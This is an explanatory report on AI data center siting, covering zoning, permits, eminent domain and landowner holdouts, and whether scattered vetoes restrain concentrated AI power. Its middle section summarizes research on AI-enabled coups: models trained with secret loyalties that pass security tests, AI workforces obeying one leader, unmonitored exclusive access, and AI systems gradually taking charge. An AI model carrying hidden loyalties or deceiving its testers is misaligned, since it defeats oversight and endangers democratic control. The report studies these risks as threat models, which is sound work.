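# Property rights and public consultation as checks on concentrated AI power

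## Who has to agree before an AI data center is built

An AI data center is one or more buildings full of computers that train or run artificial intelligence models. The largest draw as much electricity as a big city. Each must be built on land that somebody owns, in a place with zoning rules, and connected to a power line and usually a water main. People with no part in the AI industry can therefore refuse a project, slow it down or set terms for it. Property rights let an owner decline to sell, and public consultation gives residents a hearing before officials decide. People disagree about whether these powers also check concentrated AI power, meaning control over AI by so few people that others can no longer effectively resist or correct them. The answer depends largely on who can stop a project and at what stage.

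### What the buildings need

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images and permit files, counts neighboring buildings as one AI data center if they share an owner or operator and run chips specialized for AI. It ranks data centers by the electrical capacity of their computing equipment, in megawatts (MW). This excludes cooling and other equipment, which add roughly another 20 to 40 percent at peak. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic–Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest as of November, at about 1,037 MW. San Diego, for comparison, uses about 800 MW on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. Epoch AI expects about one in five of its estimates to be off by more than a factor of 1.4.

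The jump in scale is recent. Older sites of the hyperscalers (the few companies, such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, that build at the largest scale) typically connected to the grid at 20 to 50 MW, according to planner Charlie Nichols in *The Physical Footprint of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written for the American Planning Association. Nichols notes that utilities now receive requests for 300 to 1,000 MW at a single campus.

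Most of the land on a data center campus lies outside the main buildings. Epoch AI used satellite imagery to measure OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, at about 875 acres, including energy and cooling equipment. The main buildings cover a tenth of that. Epoch AI measured Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana the same way at about 2,700 acres, while Wiseman, a researcher at Penn State's energy law center, cites a press figure of 3,650 acres (Wiseman 2026). The first Colossus data center in Memphis occupies fewer than 100 acres.

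The computers run day and night and turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Cooling them takes more electricity, water, or both. Evaporative cooling uses less electricity than air-cooled chillers but more water. Because a grid failure would halt the work, operators also install backup generators, usually diesel. Wiseman mentions one site in Loudoun County, Virginia, with 245 of them.

### Federal, state and local authority

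In the United States, the states hold most of the authority over land, electricity and water. Towns and counties have only the powers their state gives them, and the main one here is zoning. The federal government may act only under powers listed in the Constitution, but those powers are broad, and a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. This is called preemption, and states can do it to local governments too. West Virginia has barred its counties and municipalities from limiting certain large data centers. Congress could perhaps do something similar nationwide under its power over interstate commerce, though no court has ruled on how far that power extends to data centers, according to a summary by Legis1 of a September 2026 report from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the research arm of Congress. Congress can't, however, order state officials to carry out its policy.

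### A one-gigawatt project, step by step

Suppose a company wants to build a one-gigawatt (1,000 MW) campus on farmland outside a small town. Recent projects use 0.5 to 1.5 acres per megawatt, according to Nichols, so the company needs between 500 and 1,500 acres. The steps overlap in practice, and a sensible developer asks about power before buying anything.

**Buying the land.** The landowners decide whether to sell, and they can refuse for any reason. A site this large may well belong to several families, any of whom can hold out. Developers often first buy an option, which lets them purchase the land later at an agreed price, so that they aren't left owning it if their application fails. Nobody has to consult the neighbors about a private sale. The neighbors may not know about it, and they generally can't sue to stop it. *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics* (Tran, 2026) recounts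 that city, county and utility officials in Hermantown, Minnesota, discussed a Microsoft project for more than a year without public notice.

Local zoning rules divide land into districts, such as residential, agricultural and industrial, and list what owners may build in each. Many codes don't mention data centers, so planners fit them into categories like warehousing. If the code allows the building "by right" in that district, planning staff only check that the plans meet fixed standards. There is typically no public hearing, and neighbors may first learn of the project when construction starts.

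A code may instead require a conditional use permit (a "special use permit" in some states), which allows a use only case by case. *Legislative Development Decisions* (Lovelady and Joyce, 2026), a training course for North Carolina officials, describes that state's process. Neighbors receive notice, witnesses testify under oath, and a board must decide on the evidence in the record, where residents' anger alone does not count as evidence.

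Farmland would more likely need a rezoning, which changes the zoning map. The planning board gives advice, the elected council or county board holds a public hearing, and its members vote with wide discretion. In North Carolina, they can also bargain by attaching conditions to the rezoning of a particular site, but the applicant must accept those conditions in writing.

Either side may end up in court. In Stokes County, North Carolina, 13 residents and four nonprofits sued over the rezoning of about 1,845 acres for a hyperscale campus. Development Docket's *Stokes County, NC Voids Data Center Rezoning After Lawsuit Exposes Flawed Process* (2026) reports that the commissioners voided their decision in April 2026 and conceded that the county had failed to give the required notice. The residents' procedural win would not in itself stop the county from starting again with proper notice.

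Developers sue as well. Michigan towns can restrict where a lawful land use goes but can't ban one for which there is a need, according to WKAR (2026), a public broadcaster. When the township board in Saline, Michigan, voted four to one in September 2025 against rezoning 575 acres, the developer immediately sued for exclusionary zoning. The board's refusal led to a settlement with better terms, but it did not keep the data center out. According to *Zoning & Land Use*, a guide from the AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns to restrict data centers, the project would use 250 acres and the community would receive $14 million for farmland preservation, fire services and other local purposes.

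**Air and water permits.** Officials have less freedom here because they apply standards set by Congress or the state legislature. A company may need a Clean Air Act permit before it installs equipment that pollutes, which on a campus that uses grid power is mostly the diesel generators. State or local agencies issue most of these permits, and they usually treat backup generators as minor sources because they seldom run, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025). Gas turbines that supply the campus full time could face a much stricter review. Builders who must fill wetlands or streams generally also need a Clean Water Act permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. Residents can comment on drafts of major permits, and they or the company can challenge the result, but the challenger has to show that the agency got the law or the facts wrong.

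A local utility usually decides whether to supply the water, because public systems provide an estimated 97 percent of what US data centers use on site, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026). In many states, the utility has a duty to serve customers in its area if it has the capacity. The International Energy Agency, which CRS cites, estimates that a 100 MW data center consumes roughly as much water per day as 2,600 households. At that rate, the campus here would consume about as much as 26,000 households, although the choice of cooling system could change that figure a great deal. Some towns lack spare capacity. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a study of data centers and public water systems, quotes a water authority representative in Newton County, Georgia, as saying "we just don't have the water."

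**Connecting to the grid.** The US grid has power to spare for most hours of the year, but planners size it for the hottest afternoons and coldest nights, when demand peaks. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026) describes how the utility or grid operator studies whether a new customer would endanger supply at the peak. If so, the customer must wait until new lines or power plants are ready. Electric utilities hold local monopolies and in return must provide universal service, so a developer who can't connect immediately usually faces a delay rather than a refusal.

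Even without a refusal, a late grid connection date can hold up a data center. The largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, while grid infrastructure typically takes several years longer to build than a data center. In *Data Centers and the Limits of Federal Infrastructure Ambition*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff warns its clients that access to power, water and transmission may matter more than formal permits. Politicians can also lengthen the wait. In August 2026 the governor of Texas ordered a pause on data center development until officials had audited the projects seeking to connect to the grid there.

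Residents have little say in the engineering study, but they can make their case to the state utility commission, which decides what large customers pay and how much of the cost of new equipment falls on everyone else. Consumer groups can take part in those cases and appeal the rulings. The company can shorten its wait by agreeing to cut its demand at peak hours or by building its own power plant. Lawson and colleagues, citing an industry database, note that about a quarter of planned data center capacity relies on companies building their own plants, but only about 2 gigawatts of such generation was running by mid-2026. A company that builds its own plant still needs air permits and fuel, and if the fuel arrives by a new interstate gas pipeline, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission must approve the pipeline's route.

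**Routing the power lines.** A gigawatt campus may need new high-voltage lines across other people's land. State regulators normally choose or approve the route after a proceeding in which landowners can object, and courts can review the decision. If the line is approved, its builder can usually use eminent domain, the state's power to take private land for public use if the owner is compensated. A farmer who could refuse to sell land for the data center may therefore have to accept its power line. Federal regulators can act as a backup and approve some interstate lines, but only in zones designated by the Department of Energy, which had not finalized any as of December 2025.

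**Federal review.** A data center on private land that takes grid power and touches no protected waters may need only state and local approvals. If the project needs federal land, federal money or certain federal permits, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) usually requires the agency involved to study the project's environmental effects before approving it. The public can comment on larger projects, and people whom the project would harm can sue over a defective study. If they win, the agency normally has to produce a better study, but it may still approve the project once it has properly examined the damage. Some states require their own reviews, but Nichols points out that elsewhere a large data center may receive very little analysis of its water and energy use. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to speed up federal permitting for data centers, which matters most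 to projects that need federal land, money or permits.

### How the powers differ

Each stage at which someone can stop or delay the project is a veto point, though not everyone involved has a veto. A resident who speaks at a hearing has only a right of consultation, while others have a right of consent, which means they can refuse.

| Who | What they can do | What can defeat them |
|---|---|---|
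| Owner of the site | Refuse to sell | A higher offer, or a different site |
| Owner on a power-line route | Object and contest the taking | Eminent domain |
| Elected council or county board | Vote against a rezoning | A developer's lawsuit, or state preemption |
| Resident | Comment, or sue over a legal error | A corrected procedure |
| State environmental agency | Deny or condition a permit | An application that meets the standards |
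| Utility or grid operator | Make the project wait | New lines, flexible demand or on-site power |
| Federal agency | Refuse its land or its permit | A design that needs neither |

To sue, a resident usually needs standing, meaning a real injury that the court can remedy. Living beside the site may be enough, but a general fear of what AI companies will do with their computers almost certainly is not. Zoning law is similarly narrow. In North Carolina, a council may impose conditions on a rezoned site only if they concern local plans and rules or the site's expected impacts, unless the applicant agrees to more. That rule easily covers noise, traffic and water, but not who controls the models inside.

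Local opposition nonetheless blocked or delayed an estimated $156 billion of data center development in 2025, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026). The Trump administration and many people in the technology industry regard the grid's slow growth as a hurdle to American competitiveness. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represented the residents in Stokes County, describes local zoning as the best and sometimes the only means communities have to influence data center development. Local powers that legislators designed for noise, wells and farmland might also restrain the few firms and governments that control the most capable AI, or they might obstruct useful building, or do both.

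## What concentrated AI power means, and the argument that scattered vetoes limit it

People use "concentrated AI power" to mean at least four things: a few firms dominating the AI market, those firms influencing politics, a small group using AI to seize the state, and ordinary people gradually losing bargaining power as AI takes over their work. These can reinforce one another. A veto over buildings, such as a refused rezoning, can only work against the kinds that need new data centers, and not all of them do.

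### Dominating the market

A few companies own most of the world's compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, mostly rent the compute they use. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You concludes that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) together probably use less than half of the world's supply.

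New construction tends to favor the largest companies, because few others can pay for the biggest campuses. The AI Now Institute says the industry's "bigger-is-better" approach benefits the firms that already control the most compute. But an AI developer can also expand by leasing computers that are already running, which doesn't require a zoning board's vote. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis and part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year.

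### Influencing politics

AI companies and their investors also spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates. According to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026), it began with $140 million, including a reported $50 million each from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The companies don't all want the same laws. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) describe PACs linked to Anthropic and OpenAI spending millions for and against "AI safety" in a New York congressional primary. Schneier and Sanders think both companies profit from the idea that controlling such powerful products is the world's most important problem.

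None of this spending requires a new building, because the companies already have the money, and a blocked project gives them, if anything, more reason to spend it. Their future influence may depend more on construction. In The New Republic's *Transcript* of a June 2026 interview, the writer and organizer Astra Taylor says that President Trump has in a sense bet his presidency on the AI industry because it has been propping up the stock market. If she is right, a nationwide halt to construction could weaken the industry's influence in Washington, though one canceled campus would not.

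### Seizing the state

Coups have always needed many willing people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three mechanisms by which AI could remove that need, even in an established democracy. The paper focuses on AI that surpasses top human experts at things like weapons design, strategic planning and hacking.

One route to concentrated power is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Soldiers can refuse to fire and civil servants can stall or leak, so even a dictator needs many people to cooperate. A leader who replaced them with AI systems would only have to control whom the systems obey. Davidson and his coauthors don't expect such obedience by default, because military systems would get close scrutiny. But a president could plausibly argue that combat robots should obey the commander in chief. If nobody has settled what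 the robots do when that commander gives an illegal order, the president may have the means for a coup. A war would make it easier to leave that question open.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties. If a company had automated its AI research, its chief executive could tell the AI researchers to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation of models, and each generation could pass it on to its successor. Years later, an army might buy systems that pass every security test and still obey someone outside the chain of command. When Forethought wrote about this risk in 2025, developers could already train models to deceive users about their intentions, but the deception was easy to discover and the training took a lot of technical work. AI researchers would do that work and replace the human colleagues who might notice it.

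The remaining mechanism is exclusive access. Rival groups could keep each other in check if they all had equally good AI, but companies use new models internally for months before releasing them and may never release the most dangerous capabilities. A chief executive or senior official could demand unrestricted, unmonitored use of these models, citing productivity or national security. Once AI accelerates AI research, a lead of a few months could mean an enormous gap in capability.

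Forethought describes four routes to a coup that use military AI. In three of them, the state has already deployed autonomous weapons, and the plotters gain control through a flawed command structure, a secret loyalty or a hack. The fourth does require construction, because the plotters rapidly and secretly build a private force, which takes robots and probably factories. A ban on data centers wouldn't stop that. A head of state might also use AI for a more conventional power grab that needs no robots, with help in finding legal loopholes, spying on opponents and winning elections.

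The computers for that kind of staff work probably exist already. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many people OpenAI's hardware could match on the tasks AI could then do. GPT-5, OpenAI's model at the time, was producing about 19 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. Someone thinking at 380 words a minute gets through roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so GPT-5 was producing as many tokens as 80 million people. But on a set of software tasks, GPT-5 used between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do what a person does in a day, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated 7 million "digital workers," with a 90 percent range from 400,000 to 300 million.

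Even a staff of 400,000 would be large for a conspiracy. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those could keep other forces from intervening. Ability would limit the plotters before numbers did, and training more capable models may well require new data centers. Once those models are trained, though, landowners and county boards have no way to prevent their misuse.

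### Losing the power to withhold labor

Power could also concentrate without any plot. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments have served people tolerably well largely because they needed people to function. Voting and consumer choice matter, but so does the need for people to do the work. Hadshar put this in terms of property in a December 2025 interview with podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, saying that people all have labor to sell and that, although a ruler can lock them up, nobody can take that labor away from them.

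In March 1920, right-wing officers and paramilitary troops seized Berlin and proclaimed a new government. Workers called a general strike, many civil servants refused to cooperate, and the putsch collapsed in five days. The strikers could obstruct the new government without owning property because they were hard to replace.

There is some systematic evidence that this kind of leverage matters. In *Who Revolts?*, Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019) collected data on the social makeup of anti-government movements worldwide from 1900 to 2006. Campaigns by industrial workers led to democracy more often than other movements did, even after the researchers allowed for other explanations. The evidence for middle-class campaigns was mixed. In a plain-language summary for PRIO, the peace research institute in Oslo, the same researchers add that peasant-led revolts rarely brought democratic reform, perhaps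 because peasants lacked the power or the motivation. This slightly weakens the case that rural landowners could take over the role of organized workers, although a Michigan farmer with a lawyer is in a very different position from a peasant under a dictatorship.

Refusal to serve works in a similar way. Rulers depend on soldiers and police, who come from the population they are supposed to control. Kulveit and colleagues note that if a government treats that population badly enough, its forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and officials can also disobey particular orders.

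A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' work also has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably willing to pay. Bates and Lien (1985) modeled this bargain in *A Note on Taxation, Development and Representative Government*. In their model, a ruler who needs revenue may have to give some taxpayers control over policy, and taxpayers differ in how easily they can put their wealth out of the ruler's reach. Governments with large oil revenues face less of this pressure. They can buy the loyalty of elites and the army while asking little of everyone else, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would do the same.

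The evidence on taxation is weaker than the evidence on strikes. Ross (2004), in *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?*, tested the idea on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found support for one version of it but not another. Boucoyannis (2015), in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, disputes the European history behind the idea, arguing that representation emerged where the state was already strong and that it began as a legal obligation rather than a right.

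If AI can do the work of clerks, soldiers and taxpayers, their refusal to cooperate no longer hinders the ruler much. Hadshar doesn't expect a country like the United States to abolish the vote. In her illustration, the parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by big tech companies, voters without jobs pick whoever offers the best handouts, and a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. Kulveit and colleagues worry at least as much that AI systems themselves, rather than any group of people, will end up in charge.

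New buildings matter far more here than they do for a coup. Seven million digital workers would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but the global workforce is hundreds of times larger than that. Replacing much of it would take far more computing than OpenAI had in 2025, as well as robots for physical work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, argues that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. Something as ordinary as a shortage of sites or electricity could interrupt it.

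### The argument in five premises

Someone whose labor no longer counts for much may still own a field or have a vote for the county board. The case for scattered vetoes treats these as another source of leverage. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. Concentrated AI power depends on continued physical building.
2. That building needs agreement or legal clearance from many independent people.
3. Their refusal is costly to the builders.
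4. The resulting leverage can serve ends beyond the site.
5. No equally independent check would replace it if governments removed it.

If all five premises are true, removing the vetoes to build faster weakens a protection against concentrated AI power. Each premise could be false while the others hold. For example, a town's refusal might be very expensive for a company (premise 3), but if the company buys the town's consent with a new fire engine, the town gains no influence over AI (premise 4). Land is also a less secure possession than labor, because the government can take it by eminent domain.

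Taylor and Saul Levin, an environmental organizer from Michigan, come closest to making the whole argument. They wrote their May 2026 Guardian article, "The fight against AI data centers isn't just about tech – it's about democracy," in reply to Holly Buck, a professor at the University at Buffalo. Buck wants to regulate AI as a public utility and thinks a moratorium, a temporary legal halt to construction, would be a strategic blunder that pushes the burdens onto other places.

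In Democracy Now!'s *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance*, Taylor says she likes the idea of democratic governance but that "you need to have leverage" to get it. She calls data centers the backbone of the AI revolution, which is roughly premise 1, and "local chokepoints," which suggests premises 2 and 3 but doesn't quite state them. She is most explicit about premise 4, saying that the fight over data centers gives people leverage to win regulation, green energy and a jobs guarantee. She comes close to premise 5 when she says that citizens without millions of dollars or a direct line to the president can exert democratic power only through protest and disruption, but she is not talking about property rights or public hearings there.

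Much of Taylor's case doesn't rely on withholding sites. In her interview with The New Republic, she responds to critics who had called the campaign whack-a-mole by saying that a proposed building gives people somewhere to find each other. She belongs to a group chat with opponents from 45 states, and she describes neighbors with little else in common discovering that they all oppose the same project. This could change national politics even if the project went ahead. Levin is just as enthusiastic. "There's so much power in this fight," he tells Hayes (2026) in *How Communities Are Fighting AI Data Centers and Winning*.

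Mahroh Jahangiri of Local Progress, a group that advises local officials, makes a more limited claim. In The New Republic's *Data Centers Are the Enemy We've All Been Waiting For*, she says that the infrastructure for corporate domination "isn't built in the cloud," and that communities are finding they have some power to refuse it. She is asserting premise 1 and, for local governments, premise 2. Brookings treats the same disputes as a proxy for public anxiety about AI and who controls it. This anxiety helps explain why people attend the hearings, but it doesn't show that refusing a site restrains anyone.

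Schneier and Sanders share Taylor's fear of concentrated power but doubt most of the strategy. They think AI companies can tolerate losing many proposals and can overcome opposition when a project really matters to them, so they reject premise 3 in all but minor cases. They also disagree with premise 5, because they see other checks, such as state regulation, taxes on AI computing and publicly controlled AI.

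Researchers who study AI takeovers give reasons for wanting more checks, but their work offers little support for scattered vetoes. Forethought proposes rules for how AI systems behave, audits for secret loyalties, and wider sharing of AI capabilities. Kulveit and colleagues are more discouraging, listing public consultation among the traditional forms of civic engagement that may become less effective as states depend less on human cooperation.

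### How far the power depends on new buildings

AI companies spend as if premise 1 were true. OpenAI's data center capacity roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, to 1.9 gigawatts, and the company internally forecast low double-digit gigawatts for 2027. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If the trend in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) continues, the hyperscalers' capital spending will reach $770 billion in 2026 and pass $1 trillion in 2027. Firms don't usually pay that much for something they could do without. But they may partly be racing one another, in which case each needs new data centers mainly because its rivals are building them.

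By You's estimate, OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If all construction stopped, they could still grow by renting computers away from everyone else, but only until they had all of them, which would be five to seven times what they began with. At OpenAI's recent pace of about fourfold growth a year, that would take 14 to 16 months. The existing stock therefore allows much more concentration, but growth would then stop quite suddenly. In You's own illustration, construction continues, and the world's compute triples every year while the two leaders quadruple theirs. Their share rises from 20 percent to about 80 percent within five years.

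AI capacity can also keep growing after data center construction stops, because owners can put better chips in existing buildings and developers can train new models on a fixed amount of compute. In Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Luke Emberson and David Roodman estimate that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, across five benchmarks in math, science and games of skill. If all of that came from getting more work out of the same machines, OpenAI's 7 million digital workers would become about 90 million after one year and more than a billion after two. The true figures must be lower, since newer chips presumably account for some of the savings, and doing well on a math benchmark isn't the same as doing a job. But even a fraction of this improvement would let existing data centers supply much more labor than they did when they opened.

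Schneier and Sanders suggest that demand for central data centers could instead fall because people run smaller models on their own phones and computers. The current boom would then resemble the fiber-optic bubble of the early 2000s. Vetoes over data centers would lose much of their force, but the companies might also lose much of their power, because their customers would no longer depend on them for every answer.

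Premise 1 is therefore fairly strong as a claim about growth, because a firm that wants to replace a large share of the world's labor, or to stay ahead of its rivals for many years, will probably need sites it doesn't yet have. The premise is much weaker as a claim about existing power, because a president or chief executive who controls today's strongest models can use them in buildings that already have permits.

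## Land ownership as a power to refuse

A company that needs a new site must get the land from an owner who, unlike a county board or a state agency, needs no reason to refuse. Ownership therefore looks like the strongest of the vetoes these parties hold, but its strength depends on whether anyone can override the owner and whether the company needs that particular land.

### Property rules and liability rules

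In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) distinguish two ways of protecting the owner of a field that somebody else wants. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the field must buy it at a price the owner accepts, and the owner can refuse every price. Under a liability rule, somebody else may take the field without the owner's agreement by paying what a court or another public body decides it is worth, even if the owner would have asked for more.

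A property rule protects a field against a neighbor who wants to buy it. If the state wants to run a highway through the same field, it can use eminent domain to replace that protection with a liability rule.

Calabresi and Melamed explain why a society might want that power with an invented tract called Guidacres, which 1,000 people own in 1,000 equal parcels. Each owner would sell a parcel for $8,000. The 100,000 residents of a nearby town would pay an average of $100 each to have a park there. The land is worth $8 million to its owners and $10 million to the town, so a sale could leave everyone better off. But the owners can guess that the town would pay $2 million more than their minimum, and each has a reason to hold out for a share of it. If their demands average more than $10,000, the sale fails. If a court sets the price, the owners can't hold out for more.

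Eminent domain also removes an owner's power to refuse. Suppose one owner insists on $12,000 when the neighbors have sold identical parcels for $10,000. This owner may be bluffing, or may love the place. Calabresi and Melamed concede that nobody can reliably tell the difference, so eminent domain pays both kinds of owner what the land is worth "objectively." That is tolerable for the bluffer, but money cannot compensate an owner who objects to the project itself for losing the power to stop it.

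### Taking land for a private company

The US Constitution lets the government take private property only for public use, and a highway clearly qualifies. Privately owned development is a harder case, and the leading decision on it is the US Supreme Court's *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005). New London, a struggling Connecticut city, had adopted a plan to redevelop a neighborhood beside Pfizer's new research center. Susette Kelo and several other owners refused to sell.

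The city won five to four in the Supreme Court. The majority interpreted "public use" as "public purpose" and deferred to the city's judgment that its plan would bring jobs and tax revenue. It also declined to rule that economic development never qualifies, since governments have long promoted it. Justice Kennedy joined the majority but wrote separately that a government may not take land to favor a particular private party if the benefits to the public are incidental or a pretext. Justice O'Connor, dissenting, thought the majority's reasoning put nearly all real estate at risk.

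Under *Kelo*, a city with a serious development plan could probably take farmland for a data center. If a county spent a year in private talks with one company and then condemned a farm for that company, a court might strike down the taking under Justice Kennedy's concurrence, which rejects takings intended to favor a particular private party with only incidental or pretextual public benefits.

State law is often stricter. Fortune (2026) reports that 45 states passed reform laws in the backlash against *Kelo*, and that the supreme courts of Michigan, Ohio and Oklahoma have barred governments from transferring land from one private owner to another purely for economic development. The laws vary in strength, and many still let a city take land it classifies as blighted. The redevelopment in New London never happened, and Pfizer eventually left.

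Courts typically still let utilities condemn land for power lines, even in states that are strict about taking land for economic development. A law professor's analysis published by the University of Dayton (2026) concludes that taking land to make the grid more reliable will likely count as a public use, especially if customers in the same state benefit. Landowners may have an argument if those customers don't benefit. In 1984, the Mississippi Supreme Court refused to let a power company condemn land for a line into Louisiana that would have served nobody in Mississippi. A line that mainly feeds data centers in another state might be open to the same objection, but on a shared grid it is hard to show which customers a line serves.

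### The arithmetic of holding out

Where a property rule does apply, the more owners a project needs to buy from, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse. If *n* owners each agree to sell with probability *p*, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is *p*ⁿ. With 100 owners who are each 99 percent likely to agree, that chance is about 37 percent. With 50 owners at 95 percent each, it is about 8 percent. A long power line may cross 400 properties. At 99 percent each, the chance that every owner agrees is under 2 percent, and raising it to 50 percent would require each owner to be about 99.8 percent likely to agree.

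The legal scholar Michael Heller gave this kind of deadlock a name in *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (1998). In a commons, such as an open fishery, people use up a resource because nobody can keep the others out. In an anticommons, so many people can block its use that nobody uses it. Heller's best-known example was post-communist Moscow, where shops stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks on the sidewalk outside. One body might hold the right to lease a shop and another the right to collect the rent, and any one of these rights holders could block a tenant.

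Heller described this deadlock as waste, whereas in the case for scattered vetoes it is a safeguard, at least if the unused resource is a site for an AI data center. But *p*ⁿ, the chance that all *n* owners agree, is the same for a hospital or a railway, so a society that relies on holdouts to stop dangerous projects will also lose some good ones.

The formula exaggerates the owners' power because it treats their decisions as independent. Neighbors talk to each other, hire the same lawyer and hear the same rumors. Once a few have sold, staying becomes less attractive to the rest, who face living beside a construction site. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a version of Guidacres in which the owners are all relatives who agree on a price of $8 million at a family banquet because they realize they would all lose by holding out. In the extreme case, where 50 owners follow one respected neighbor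 who is 95 percent likely to agree, the chance that all of them sell is 95 percent, compared with 8 percent if they decided independently. But if that neighbor refuses, the developer faces 50 refusals at once, which helps opponents of the project. Buyers can also change *p* by offering more money.

A developer seldom needs every owner to sell. Suppose a company approaches 40 owners, each with an 80 percent chance of selling, and its campus requires 28 parcels. Its chance of success is about 0.2 percent if it needs 28 specific parcels and about 96 percent if any 28 will do. Actual parcels have to adjoin one another, so the real chance lies between these figures, but the company can usually design the site around an owner who refuses. It can also try other sites. Even if it has only an 8 percent chance of assembling any one site, trying ten unrelated sites gives it a 57 percent chance of getting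 at least one.

### Refusing $26 million in Kentucky

Ida Huddleston, 82, has lived on the same farmland outside Maysville, Kentucky, since she was 16. *Meet the 82-year-old Kentucky grandma who turned down $26 million* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a buyer described only as a major AI company approached dozens of landowners in Mason County in the spring of 2025. It offered Huddleston about $60,000 an acre for her 71 acres, and it offered her daughter, Delsia Bare, $48,000 an acre for 463 acres. Farmland in the county sells for roughly $6,000 an acre.

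A liability rule such as eminent domain can frighten an owner into selling even if nobody invokes it. Bare briefly signed a contract, and has said that she did so partly out of fear of what might happen if the company invoked eminent domain. She has also said that the developers pressing her wouldn't identify themselves. A private company can't condemn a farm unless a government gives it that power, so the danger may have been small. But at the farmland rate, the family's 534 acres would have been worth about $3.2 million, an eighth of the company's offer, although a good lawyer would have argued for more.

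Bare and her mother then backed out. Other owners at the site refused to sell too. The television station LEX 18 reported that Andy Grosser and his father, Timothy, rejected nearly $8 million for their farm. These owners had the power that a property rule is supposed to give, since no offer was high enough to persuade them and nobody took their land.

The project went ahead without them. The company assembled more than 2,000 acres from willing sellers, and in May 2026 county officials gave final approval to rezoning 28 properties, as Snyder (2026) reported in *Mason County gives final approval on rezoning properties for data center construction*. A residents' group had already sued the county over its handling of the plan. If the data center is built, it will stand next to the Huddleston farm.

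Similar refusals have made news elsewhere. A Pennsylvania farmer turned down almost $16 million, according to *Pennsylvania Farmer Turns Down Nearly $16 Million Offer From Data Center Developers* (Roepel, 2026). Such stories are weak evidence of how common refusal is, because reporters are much less interested in farmers who accept the money, and enough owners in Mason County did accept.

### Refusing surveyors in Maryland

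A power line is harder to move than a campus because it has to connect two places. The Maryland Piedmont Reliability Project would run 67 miles through Baltimore, Carroll and Frederick counties. Its route is 150 feet wide and crosses more than 400 properties, according to Baltimore Fishbowl's *Court upholds eminent domain for MPRP in Maryland*. PJM, the regional grid operator, chose PSEG to build it.

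PSEG and opponents of the line disagree about how much it is for data centers. PSEG lists data center growth and the retirement of old power plants among its reasons for the project. Joanne Frederick, a landowner who leads the opposition group Stop MPRP, believes the line would mainly serve data centers in Northern Virginia.

PSEG applied in December 2024 for a state certificate to build a major power line. Without the certificate, it can't build the line or condemn land for it. Maryland's Power Plant Research Program, which checks such applications, wanted field studies of the route, which required PSEG to enter people's property. Many owners refused. PSEG offered studies based on secondary sources instead, but the program couldn't verify them and declared the application incomplete, so the owners' refusals delayed the project for a while.

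PSEG sued for access. Under Maryland law, a body "having the power of eminent domain" may send surveyors onto private land. The owners replied that PSEG wouldn't have that power until it got its certificate. A federal judge nonetheless granted a preliminary injunction in June 2025 letting the surveyors in. An appeals court upheld it against 117 of the owners in August 2026, in *PSEG Renewable Transmission LLC v. Arentz Family, LP*, published by FindLaw.

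The judges objected mainly that the owners' reading made the law circular, because PSEG needed surveys to get the certificate and would have needed the certificate to do the surveys. The majority reasoned that the legislature can't have intended to leave builders with no route to approval, so PSEG probably acquired the power for survey purposes when the state program told it to do the studies. The judges also held that brief, limited entry of this kind isn't a taking, so the owners can claim for damage but not for the intrusion itself.

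If the owners had won, any one of them could have blocked the state's review by refusing entry. The ruling left them with a right to argue in that review. It did not decide whether PSEG may build.

Some landowners kept resisting anyway. In July, the trial judge held one resident in contempt and ordered her to pay $2,000 after she obstructed and threatened surveyors (Condon, 2026, *Surveys for Piedmont power line can continue, appellate court rules*). He also let US marshals accompany survey crews onto a handful of properties. In November, a group of the landowners asked the US Supreme Court to take the case (Birle, 2026, *Supreme Court urged to protect homeowners' property rights re data case*).

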